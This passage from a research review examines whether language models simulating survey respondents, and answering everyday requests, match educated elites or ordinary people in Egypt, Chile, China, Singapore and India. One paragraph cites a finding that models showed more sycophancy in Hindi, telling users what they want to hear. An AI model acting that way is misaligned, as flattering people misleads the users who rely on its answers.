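Outside Europe, researchers have mostly used persona prompting to test how well models imitate real survey respondents. Some split the results by education, class or religion, but their figures measure how accurately a model simulates each group when prompted to, not whether its default answers are closest to those of elites.

### 303 Egyptians and their American twins

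AlKhamissi and colleagues came closest to comparing how well models simulate Cairo graduates and villagers. Their 2024 results are dated because all four models they tested are obsolete: GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B-Chat, mT0-XXL (a multilingual model) and AceGPT-13B-Chat (the Llama model with further training on Arabic and English text).

The researchers matched each of the 303 Egyptians in their sample with an American who had the same social traits. They gave a model a short description of each person, such as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum with higher education and a lower-middle-class identity, and had it answer 30 questions as that person. They put each question in four wordings, in English and in Arabic, sampled five answers to each wording, and kept the most common one.

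The models averaged 47.2 out of 100 for the Egyptians and 59.1 for the Americans on the soft score, which gives partial credit for near misses. They exactly matched the person's answer 27 per cent of the time for the Egyptians and 34 per cent for the Americans.

Part of the gap comes from leaving out the questions on which the twins agreed. Counting all answers raises the Egyptian average to 50.7 and lowers the American one to 58.5, which reduces the gap from 11.9 points to 7.7.

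The Egyptian score may be no better than guessing. A model that picks at random scores 58 on this measure if people's answers are spread evenly over four ordered options, and 50 if they are spread evenly over two. The comparison is rough because guessing scores much lower on questions with unordered options or when the real person said "don't know".

The choice of questions also limits what the experiment can show about values. Eight of the 30 questions are about trust in institutions and groups such as banks, the United Nations and people of another religion. None is about divorce, homosexuality or men's right to a job, and only two are about religion.

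Some of the questions put to the model also differed in meaning from the ones Egyptians answered. The researchers did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they asked ChatGPT to write questions from short descriptions. The WVS asks people which groups they would not want as neighbours, but one published rewording asks how important it is to have immigrant neighbours. Another asks whether the respondent is uncertain that immigration increases crime.

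### Class and education among the Egyptians

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that scores rose with social class and education, and were higher for men than for women and for older people than for younger ones. Their main chart averages over both countries, all four models and both languages. Each Egyptian respondent is matched with an American who has the same education, so the rise with education can't be due to Americans being better educated. But it could come entirely from the American respondents. If scores rose by 8 points with education among Americans and not at all among Egyptians, the chart would show a rise of 4 points.

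The evidence for the lowest step of the education gradient is also very weak, because only seven of the 303 Egyptians had lower education, against 171 with middle and 125 with higher education. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, an average over seven people has a standard error of about 3. The class groups are all larger than seven, with 25 lower-class, 90 working-class, 124 lower-middle-class and 64 upper-middle-class people, but nobody in the sample was upper class.

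The sample had few less educated people, probably because each Egyptian had to be paired with a similar American and few Americans have so little schooling. The pairing also made the Egyptians unrepresentative, as about 41 per cent of them had higher education, compared with 21 per cent of Egypt's full WVS sample. If models imitate educated Egyptians better, the average for the whole country would be lower than 47.2.

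The researchers predicted that models would do worse at simulating a working-class person in Aswan, in the far south, than an upper-middle-class person in Cairo. They did not really test this, because their sample has 53 people from Cairo but only three from Aswan, and they published no scores by region. Combining the six governorates from Beni Suef south to Aswan would have given them 43 people, but it would not have isolated villagers, because the descriptions gave each person's region but not whether they lived in a city or a village.

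### Anthropological prompting

The best evidence on Egyptians alone comes from a second experiment, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to improve GPT-3.5's imitations in English. In the ordinary prompt, they told the model that others would read its answer and that it should convince them the answer came from the person described. This instruction may well encourage stereotypes, because a stereotypical answer is often the most convincing.

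The new method, called anthropological prompting, gave the model a list of considerations from fieldwork, including the difference between how insiders and outsiders see a question, and the influence of kinship, income, age, place and personal experience. The model had to write a paragraph of reasoning before it chose an answer. Its soft score for Egyptians rose from 48.3 to 51.0, and exact matches rose from 24 to 28 per cent, even though the model answered only once. With the ordinary prompt, the researchers took the most common of five answers.

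Scores also became more equal across classes and education levels, so GPT-3.5 had probably matched some groups of Egyptians better than others before, although the researchers give no figures for the size of the gap. They also didn't test the model reasoning without the anthropological list, so the improvement may come simply from reasoning before answering.

The change in the gradient matters more here than the improvement, because GPT-3.5 had the same default answers under both prompts. If asking for an imitation in a different way makes the gradient smaller, the gradient can't directly measure how close those defaults are to each class.

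### What Arabic prompts changed

The same study is an early test of whether a local language brings a model closer to local people. These are the soft scores:

| Model | Egyptians, in English | Egyptians, in Arabic | Americans, in English | Americans, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
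| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Three of the four models imitated Egyptians better in Arabic, but only AceGPT's gain is robust. When the answers the twins shared are also counted, GPT-3.5's gain falls from 3.1 points to 0.8 and mT0's becomes a small loss, while AceGPT still gains 3.2. Llama 2, which was trained on little Arabic, did worse in Arabic with or without the shared answers.

AceGPT is a Llama model with extra training. That training raised its score for imitating Egyptians in Arabic by 4.8 points and lowered its score for imitating Americans in English by 9.4 points.

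If the local-elite default holds, prompting in Arabic should bring models closer mainly to educated Egyptians. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not publish the gains from Arabic by class or education, so their results can't confirm this. They used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not speak in everyday life, and suggest that Egyptian Arabic would bring models closer still. People learn the standard language at school and read it in newspapers, so prompts in it could plausibly steer a model towards the views of educated writers. Repeating the test in both varieties, with separate scores for graduates, would show whether it does.

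### Chile and the problem of unpredictable people

If poor Chileans disagree among themselves more than rich ones do, a model will predict the poor respondents' answers less accurately, even if it represents both groups equally well. Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) tried to correct for this in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*.

Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-13B, to predict how individual Chileans and Americans had voted for president and what they thought about abortion. For Chileans, the models also predicted votes in the 2022 referendum on a new constitution. The models received a description of each person's education, religion, gender, age, ideology and party. To estimate how predictable people were, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same respondents and used its accuracy as a ceiling.

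Llama-13B did best overall:

| Question | Llama-13B's accuracy | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote, United States | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Presidential vote, Chile | 69% | 90% | 77% |
| Abortion, United States | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Abortion, Chile | 52% | 97% | 54% |
| Referendum, Chile | 65% | 92% | 71% |

The gap between the countries on the presidential vote is convincing, because the two ceilings are almost the same. The adjusted gap on abortion is unconvincing, because dividing by very different ceilings, 97 per cent for Chileans and 70 per cent for Americans, turns a raw gap of 9 points into one of 33. The random forest that set these ceilings was tested on the same people it was trained on, so it could partly memorise their answers. It is hard to believe that a few social traits determine so much more of Chileans' views on abortion than of Americans'.

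Much of the advantage in predicting American votes also came from the political details in the descriptions. When Abeliuk and colleagues removed those details, Llama-13B's accuracy fell to 61 per cent for Americans and 54 per cent for Chileans, a gap of only 7 points. Knowing that an American is a Democrat is almost enough to predict their vote, but party and ideology helped the model much less with Chileans.

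Within Chile, the researchers used a regression to see whose answers Llama-13B got right across the three questions, holding the other traits constant. Converting their coefficients into odds gives the following:

| Chileans compared | Ratio of the odds of a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Low against high education | 0.60 |
| Medium against high education | 0.70 |
| Oldest group against young adults | 0.68 |
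| Women against men | 0.79 |
| Religious against non-religious | 0.79 |
| Rural against urban | 0.96 |
| Low against high income | 0.99 |

For example, if the model was right about 65 per cent of highly educated people, it would be right about 53 per cent of otherwise similar people with low education. Llama-13B predicted educated people better, but the differences between urban and rural people and between income groups were too small to distinguish from zero. In the United States, education made no clear difference, but the model did worse with people on low incomes.

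The regression does not adjust for how predictable each group's answers are. In a separate comparison that divides each group's accuracy by its ceiling, Llama-13B still did worse with Chileans who were female, older, less educated or lower in social class. The education gap was much smaller in the United States. The researchers chart these adjusted gaps but describe only their direction, and their discussion of the chart does not cover religion. The memorisation problem also affects the adjustment, so the direction of the gaps is more trustworthy than any precise size would be.

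Combinations of traits help explain the errors. The model's extra errors were concentrated among religious women. It predicted non-religious women about as well as men, whether or not the men were religious. The education gap was largest on the political left, where people with low education had about a fifth of the odds of a correct prediction that highly educated people had. Religious left-wingers had half the odds of non-religious ones.

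A model that portrays left-wing Chileans as educated and secular would make these mistakes. This bias is more specific than a general neglect of less educated people. It may well come from training text in which educated people wrote most of the left-wing opinions, but it concerns how the model portrays left-wingers, not its own answer about abortion.

### Poor graduates in China

The finding mentioned earlier, that DeepSeek-V3 failed to capture the views of poorer and less educated Chinese people on capitalism, rests on a single question. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, asked models whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They compared the models' answers with those of 2,000 people from a large Chinese online survey:

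| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 54% | 50% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 42% | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11% | 57% | 27% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 57% | 42% | 55% | 53% |

Three of the models did far worse at imitating people on low incomes than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so their errors must have been consistent.

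Qi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, although it looks fairer, gave the same answer for 99.9 per cent of the low-income people and 96 per cent of those without a degree. It was correct for 55 per cent of the low-income group, so roughly that share must have chosen this answer. The other three models evidently predicted that poor people would give a different answer about healthcare for the rich.

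Kumagae and Kaneko warn that simulation can flatten groups or caricature them, which are two different failures. Qwen2.5 flattened the poor by giving them all one opinion, while the other three models seem to have caricatured them. Because Qwen2.5's answer happened to be the most common opinion, accuracy alone would make it look as though the model represented poor people well.

The sample also represents ordinary Chinese people poorly. It came from an online survey, and 1,662 of the 2,000 respondents had a degree. Only 338 did not, so at least 540 of the 878 low-income respondents were graduates. The income gap is therefore mostly about low-income graduates, some of whom may have been students, and is weak evidence about farmers or factory workers.

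The direction of the education gap also depends on the model and the question. On abortion, DeepSeek-V3 correctly predicted the views of 57 per cent of American graduates and 46 per cent of other Americans. GPT-4o was less accurate for graduates, at 36 per cent, than for others, at 43 per cent. If simulation errors reflected a general closeness to educated people, the gap should not change direction so easily.

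The researchers published no breakdown by income or education for the other four Chinese questions, which covered subjects such as foreign aid and traditional education. Prompts in Chinese made most models more accurate on the capitalism question but did not consistently help on the others. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024), an earlier study that used GPT-3.5, found accuracy close to random guessing for Chinese opinion and reported results only by topic.

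### Religion and ethnicity in Singapore

Singapore's wave 7 sample of 2,012 people has attracted two detailed studies, but neither reports how accuracy varies with education or class. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, divided the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They asked models for the most common answer in each group to 214 questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57 per cent of the time. Seven small open models averaged 45 per cent, and were more accurate for some groups than others:

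| Group | Small models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chinese Protestants | 49% |
| Chinese with no religion | 49% |
| Chinese Catholics | 47% |
| Indian Muslims | 46% |
| Chinese Buddhists | 44% |
| Indian Hindus | 44% |
| Malay Muslims | 44% |

The researchers describe a bias towards young, male, Chinese and Christian people. Judging by the table, religion matters a good deal, at least among the Chinese, because the models did no better with Chinese Buddhists than with Indian Hindus. They did as well with Protestants as with people of no religion, so the results don't support a simple preference for secular people. If Singapore's Protestants are more likely than its Buddhists to have degrees, education could explain part of the difference between the two groups. The researchers could check this, because the WVS records each respondent's education.

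Fine-tuning the small models on the answers of some groups raised the share of answers they predicted exactly for other groups from 45 to 62 per cent. It also made this accuracy more equal across groups. But inequality grew when measured by how far off the answers were. Before the training, the average error for the best-matched group was 28 per cent below that for the worst-matched group, and afterwards it was about 34 per cent below.

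A group's most common answer is a crude summary of its views. Suppose 40 per cent of graduates and 70 per cent of other people say divorce is never justifiable, and the remaining graduates spread their answers over the other nine points of the scale. "Never" is then the most common answer in both groups. A model that gives this answer gets full marks for both, even though their views differ greatly.

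Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and richer descriptions. They gave it 14 traits of each Singaporean, including education, parents' education, job and class, and simulated each person 30 times. They did this once with a few questions at a time and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The table gives average ratings from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable):

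| Is it justifiable? | Real Singaporeans | A few questions at a time | All questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Homosexuality | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Casual sex | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Parents beating children | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Claiming benefits without entitlement | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The simulated Singaporeans were more relaxed than real ones about divorce and sex, but stricter about benefit fraud and beating children. Apart from divorce, these topics also contributed most to models' American lean in the comparison of Chinese and American publics described earlier. GPT-5.4's own values may therefore have affected the simulated answers despite the descriptions. This is a guess, because Lam and colleagues did not ask the model the questions without a description.

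The simulated people also agreed with one another far more than real people did. On average, the standard deviation of their answers was about 24 per cent of the real figure. On seven of the moral questions, including theft and benefit fraud, every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer in every run. The main exception was homosexuality, where answers had about two-thirds of the real spread. Even a recent model given detailed information about each person's schooling, work and family can therefore produce much the same answer for nearly everyone.

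### No education split for Nigeria

None of the studies described here publishes results by class or education for Nigeria. *SimBench*, the collection of simulation tests that includes Afrobarometer questions, comes closest. The models it tested were comparatively good at predicting how whole populations answered ordinary opinion questions such as Afrobarometer's. *SimBench* then took the questions on which social groups differ most and measured how much worse five leading models of early 2025 were at predicting a particular group's answers than the whole population's.

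| Trait that defined the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.2 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

On this scale, 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. The best model in the collection scored 41. Education made answers only modestly harder to predict, while religious practice had a much larger effect.

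These figures pool Afrobarometer with surveys from Europe, Latin America, the United States and elsewhere, so they may not hold for Africa. They also do not show which groups caused the losses, because the average change for education would look the same whether a model did worse with graduates, with people who never finished school, or with both.

More educated people usually distrust institutions more in Nigeria, but less in Europe. A model that has learned the European pattern could therefore make its worst mistakes about graduates in Lagos, so it would be risky to assume that less educated Nigerians are always harder to imitate.

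*SimBench* compared 13 base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The extra training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them where opinion was most evenly divided. If this holds in Egypt, instruction-tuned models should do well on the importance of God, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, and much less well on divorce.

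Work on South Africa and Brazil has the same gap as the work on Nigeria. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, used GPT-3.5 to imitate WVS respondents in six countries, including South Africa, Brazil and Singapore. They asked the model whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. It did best in Western, English-speaking and developed countries, above all the United States. They also found differences by education and social class, but tested for these only among Americans.

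### When imitation reveals a default

In this example with invented numbers, Egyptian graduates rate divorce at 5 on average and villagers rate it at 3. Four models all have a default answer of 6, so their defaults are equally far from each group. They differ only in what they do with a description of a person:

| What the model does | Answer as a graduate | Answer as a villager | Error for graduates | Error for villagers |
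|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the description | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Imitates both accurately | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures villagers | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Caricatures graduates | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Only the first model's imitation errors equal the distances between its default and the two groups. Judged by their errors, the second model would seem to have no bias towards graduates and the fourth would seem to favour villagers, although both have the same default as the first. Simulation accuracy is therefore most informative about a model's default when simulation fails because the description hardly changes the answers.

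Some models seem to vary their answers too little from one described respondent to another. The small Llama models in the Indian experiment barely changed their opinions when told to answer as members of a religious group, and GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans gave a very narrow range of answers to most moral questions, on which real Singaporeans' views vary widely. Other results look more like caricature, such as DeepSeek-V3's answers for poor Chinese respondents. Unless the model is also run without a description, a researcher can't tell how much each failure contributes to a particular gradient.

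Studies that use only personas may understate how much closer a model's default answers are to those of educated people than to those of less educated people. They would have done so for the two small models that Taday Morocho and colleagues tested on Americans. If a model caricatures poor people, such studies could just as easily overstate the difference.

If a model imitates villagers well, ignorance of their views can't explain its default answers. Poor imitation is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or fail to use it. GPT-3.5 seems to have failed to use knowledge it had before it received the anthropological prompt.

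Researchers could test this directly with the 303 matched pairs of Egyptians and Americans that AlKhamissi and colleagues assembled. They could ask current models the original WVS questions, including the one on divorce, without describing a respondent, and compare the answers with those of the 125 Egyptians with higher education, the 178 without it, and the Americans matched to each group. These four groups, already balanced by age, sex and class across the two countries, would help separate a Western default from an educated one. Repeating the questions in Arabic would also test for a local-elite default.

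## Answers to everyday requests in Hindi, English and other languages

People ask chatbots for help with a wedding toast, a job application or a difficult parent far more often than they ask them to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10. The replies to these everyday requests reflect values that the user never mentioned.

If someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," a model that rates the importance of God at 5 out of 10 might say that healing takes time and suggest seeing a counsellor, or it might speak of faith and prayer. Its survey answers don't show which reply the person would get. *D2VBench* (2026), a collection of everyday dilemmas, similarly argues that either-or questions hide conflicts between values that free text reveals.

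Models seem to leave religion out where believers most rely on it. Wingate and colleagues found that the models they tested mentioned religion more readily in answers about death or the meaning of life than about grief, marriage or addiction. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests advice to religious people, reports that five models answered in the style of secular counselling when users did not declare a faith. For example, they presented a binding religious ruling as an option that some people find helpful. This finding comes from reading a sample of poorly rated conversations, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

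Counselling is a graduate profession, and its style fits the secular, highly educated subculture Berger describes better than it fits the general public in most countries. This is an inference, and it may not hold in Egypt, where graduates are about as devout as other Egyptians and might like advice in that style no more than villagers would.

### What 15,000 people preferred

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared people's preferences with models' own replies to 60 everyday requests. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and picked a favourite from four short replies to each. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four. One was its default reply, two expressed values at opposite ends of a scale, and one was balanced. About 70 per cent of the requests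 used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel scales, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

A person who always picked the traditional reply scored 0 on the first scale, and one who always picked the secular-rational reply scored 1. The second scale ran from survival at 0 to self-expression at 1. The main analysis excluded choices of the default reply.

The researchers then had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others now well behind the best, answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the quarter of the map that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. In every country, people's scores were centred on the middle of the map and spread into all four quarters. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on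 both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

That figure exaggerates the mismatch if much of the spread among people is noise, as it may well be. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, each person saw about seven per scale. Americans picked the default reply 61 per cent of the time, so only about three choices determined an American's score on each scale. People who chose among the three other replies at random would also have scores centred on the middle, and about 40 per cent of them would be at or above the midpoint on both scales. The models' scores average over all the requests, so they vary much less by chance. The models' lean is still real, but the study is weaker evidence about how much people differ.

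The choices of the default reply are more informative about countries:

| Country | Share of choices that went to Llama's default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice would give the default reply 25 per cent of the time. People everywhere chose it more often than that, but Indians did so much less often than Americans. Careless answering is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because if attentive Indians had the same tastes as Americans, nearly three-quarters of Indians would have had to choose at random. Only Americans read the replies entirely in the original English, which may have made the default more popular there, but French and Italian people also read translations and still picked it far more often than Indians did.

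This ranking fits a Western default. It would also fit an educated default if Indian graduates picked the default reply about as often as American graduates, and other Indians rarely did. Zhang and colleagues report these choices by country, not by education, region or religion, so we can't tell from their published results which explanation is right. They found that the Inglehart–Welzel scales, which clearly separate countries on questions about God and abortion, did not separate them on everyday requests. They suggest that this is because the requests were not political. For example, an Indian and an American may disagree about abortion but want the same kind of help with public speaking.

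### Which Indians took part

YouGov matched each national sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. Such quotas set how many less educated people take part, but not which ones. In India, participants had to read 80 short replies in Hindi or English, which excluded people who couldn't read. Nearly half the people Pew interviewed in India had no formal schooling. The quotas also did not cover caste, religion or whether people lived in a village.

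Half the Indian participants chose to read in English, although only about one Indian in ten reported speaking it in the 2011 census. Some may have chosen English because they speak Tamil or Bengali and do not read Hindi well. Even so, the sample probably represents Indians who are online and comfortable with written text, including some with little schooling, but it can't represent farm labourers who never went to school.

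Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a dataset in which a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators made 233,319 comparisons between replies. This group is much less representative because all its members needed some English. Among the 1,192 Indians, 69 per cent were men, 74 per cent were under 35 and 82 per cent had completed at least post-secondary education. In Brazil, 74 per cent of the annotators had that much education.

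The first set of replies in every conversation included Llama's default reply, so researchers could check whether Indian graduates chose it more often than non-graduates did. About 180 of the Indian annotators had at most secondary education, which is enough for a rough comparison. If graduates chose the default clearly more often, that would be evidence that everyday replies suit educated Indians better, though only among Indians who know English.

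The study also found that the models gave more varied replies when asked to. When a model answered the same request four times, the set included a traditional answer in only 15 per cent of cases and one expressing survival values in 30 per cent. Asking for four replies with "diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. Variety matters for training because a person who wants a religious reply can't choose one from four secular ones. When the researchers tried to tune a small Llama model towards traditional values using ordinary sets of replies, a judge preferred the tuned model on that measure 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With the more diverse sets, the figure was 81 per cent.

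### What changes in Hindi

In French, Italian and Portuguese, most of the 21 models stayed in the secular-rational and self-expressive quarter, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to introduce a paper on Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement when asked in English, but in Hindi it wrote that Wikipedia is free, neutral and accurate and saves time.

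The Hindi text probably doesn't express the values of Hindi speakers. It is plainer than the English text and repeats some phrases almost word for word, which is to be expected from a small model that writes Hindi less well than English. The judge had to choose which of two replies was more self-expressive even if neither had much to do with the scale, so it could have taken plain writing as a sign of survival values. On the Hindi replies with known labels, the judge was right 80 per cent of the time for the traditional scale and 88 per cent for the survival scale.

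Hindi may also make models more agreeable. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) tested four open models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and found rates 12 to 16 percentage points higher in Hindi than in English. According to its title, the increase comes from cultural adaptation of the prompts. The study used only 50 prompts per model. If a request in Hindi reveals a traditional outlook, an agreeable model could echo it even if the model's default outlook is the same in Hindi as in English.

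There is some evidence that the language of a prompt can itself make religion more prominent in a model's output. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), a model generated friendships among simulated people in the United States. Switching the prompt from English to Hindi made the same people's friendships divide much more by religion, while division by politics hardly changed. This suggests that the model associates Hindi with religious division, but doesn't show that it would give a Hindi speaker more religious advice.

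Personal advice does not shift consistently with language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models with ten dilemmas, about matters such as arranged marriage and caring for parents, on behalf of users from ten countries. When both the English and local-language prompts stated the user's country, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly less individualist advice in the local language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more, each by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

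### Majority, elite or stereotype

A user can also reveal a country by naming it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested several ways of doing this, using survey questions rather than everyday requests. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between a model and the relevant public, compared with the plain English question. That question gave distances of 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean the distance grew.

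| Model | Local language only | "I am from" the country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Saying "I am from India" is closest to what a real user might do, and it removed at most about a tenth of the distance. Asking for a prediction about Indians removed more of it for three of the four models, but making such a prediction is a different task from advising an Indian user.

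The gains were largest for Arabic-speaking countries, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, and for questions about religion. *The Culture Within* (2026) offers a likely reason for the difference between countries. In the three open models it examined, the more a country's name changed a model's internal state, the more it improved the model's answers. Naming the United States changed the internal state least, as though that country were already the models' default.

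The study doesn't always show whether naming a country brings a model closer to that country's majority or to its elite, because it scores each answer against the whole national distribution. A higher score means that the model's answers have moved towards the middle of national opinion. On the importance of God, that brings the model closer to both Egyptian graduates and villagers. On divorce or women's work, the same gain could come from moving towards either group. Scoring the answers separately against graduates and everyone else would show which group the model had moved towards, and the WVS data make this possible.

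*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of how appropriate various behaviours are in different societies with surveys, mostly of university students. GPT-5's estimates for the general public had a correlation of only 0.28 with the students' answers, and asking explicitly about students raised it to 0.30. This hints that GPT-5's estimates for a country don't mainly reflect its educated people, because if they did, they should have fitted the students' answers better.

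Some errors look more like stereotypes. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and overestimated Latin Americans' optimism about science. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GPT-5's answers to a questionnaire on cultural values were 202 units from Iran's before a prompt for Iran and 203 after it. The prompt did move the answers to within 84 units of China's and 113 of India's, so they seem to have become vaguely Asian rather than Iranian. A correct answer can also come from a stereotype. Wang points out that agreement with a national average doesn't show whether a model has learned people's attitudes or what others say about them.

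In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, the advice was more individualist than World Values Survey averages by 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India, and less individualist by 0.43 in Japan. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype. But the study compares a judge's rating of the advice with national averages on questions such as whether divorce is justifiable, as if both used the same scale. Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the lowest, so a model that gave everyone identical advice would produce much the same contrast. The study also counted English as Nigeria's local language, so a third of the Nigerian prompts contained no sign of Nigeria.

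### Training on a country's survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to train a country's values into a model. They took 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the country's population by sex, age and education. Other models then turned each person's answers into invented requests, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. Tuning a small Llama model on one country's data reduced its error in matching that country's cultural profile by up to 28 per cent.

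The profile, however, comes from GLOBE, a survey of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. A model that moves closer to "India" on this measure may be moving closer to Indian managers. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies, and they rated the tuned models' replies as more typical of their country. These raters were workers on Prolific, an online platform, who reported what they thought their compatriots valued rather than their own preferences. Both tests could therefore favour models that match how educated people see their country.

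The tests all concern whole countries, but the data would support a comparison by education. Researchers could tune one model on Indian graduates' answers and another on other Indians' answers, then see which changed less from the original. A sample of 100 contains too few graduates for this, but the method would work on the full survey.

### Language as a sign of class

People with more schooling are more likely to write to a chatbot in English in India, or in formal Arabic in Egypt. They also write much of the English text from India and the formal Arabic text from Egypt, so models could learn to associate these languages with schooling. If so, a request in English might get an answer suited to a Delhi lawyer, and one in Hindi an answer suited to a shopkeeper in Bihar. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here has tested it.

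*The AI Gap* (2025) collected 6,482 real prompts and found that those from people in lower social classes averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for those from people in upper classes. The upper-class prompts were also slightly more abstract. The wording of a request therefore carries some information about class even within one language, but these findings don't show whether models respond to it with different values.

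English may also fail to evoke a local elite because models seem to assume that a request in English comes from the United States if it names no country. An Indian lawyer who writes in English would then get the default American answer, which could differ from the views of other Indian lawyers. In Nigeria, English is the official language, so using it is a weaker sign of high status than choosing English over Hindi in India.

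Arabic has a similar complication because its dialects vary widely across and within countries, as *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) notes. A request in Egyptian Arabic is less formal than one in Modern Standard Arabic, but it also indicates the user's country. Modern Standard Arabic doesn't indicate a country, so a reply in it might suit a different one from the user's. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of questions meant to reflect Arab culture, where the answer marked correct for a man's outfit at a family gathering was a robe and headscarf. That is right for some Gulf countries but wrong elsewhere. Keleg also notes that the same person may use dialect, Standard Arabic and English or French in different situations, so a choice of language can reflect the occasion as much as the speaker's class.

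A fair test would state the country in every version of a request and change only the language. Jeripity Venkata did this but compared the advice with national averages. Researchers could instead ask Indian graduates and Indians who left school early whether they prefer the English or the Hindi replies, with both translated into the language each person reads best. If graduates preferred the replies originally written in English and early school leavers preferred those originally written in Hindi, the language of a request would be acting as a marker of class.

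## Who writes and rates the text that models learn from

A request in English could mark an Indian user as educated only if educated people wrote most of the Indian English in a model's training data. Whatever values a default answer reflects must likewise come from somewhere in training, and there are four likely sources:

| Possible source | How it would work | Default it would favour |
|---|---|---|
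| Western text | Most of the text comes from Western countries | Western |
| Text by educated urban people elsewhere | Cairo lawyers write more online than villagers do | Local-elite |
| Raters' preferences | Raters reward replies that fit their own values | Depends on who the raters are |
| Developers' written rules | Company staff decide what counts as helpful or harmful | Western or educated |

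All four could push a model towards accepting divorce, so a tolerant answer doesn't reveal its source.

### Who is online and who writes

Worldwide, 85 per cent of urban residents and 58 per cent of rural residents use the internet, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). The urban rate is 1.1 times the rural rate in Europe and 2.6 times the rural rate in Africa.

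Internet access varies widely within Nigeria. The National Population Commission's *2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey* found that 26 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had used the internet in the past year, with 72 per cent in Lagos and 3 per cent in Kebbi, a state in the largely Hausa-speaking north-west. Only 14 per cent of the women had higher education, so they could make up at most just over half of the women who had used the internet. The published summary doesn't break down internet use by education, so it doesn't give their actual share.

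Good Authority, a political science website, reports that in surveys across 31 African countries, 69 per cent of people with higher levels of education regularly get news from digital media, compared with about 22 per cent of those with at most primary schooling. The gap has grown by 11 percentage points since 2014. Afrobarometer finds that radio news reaches urban and rural Africans almost equally, but broadcasts leave much less text than digital media for AI companies to collect.

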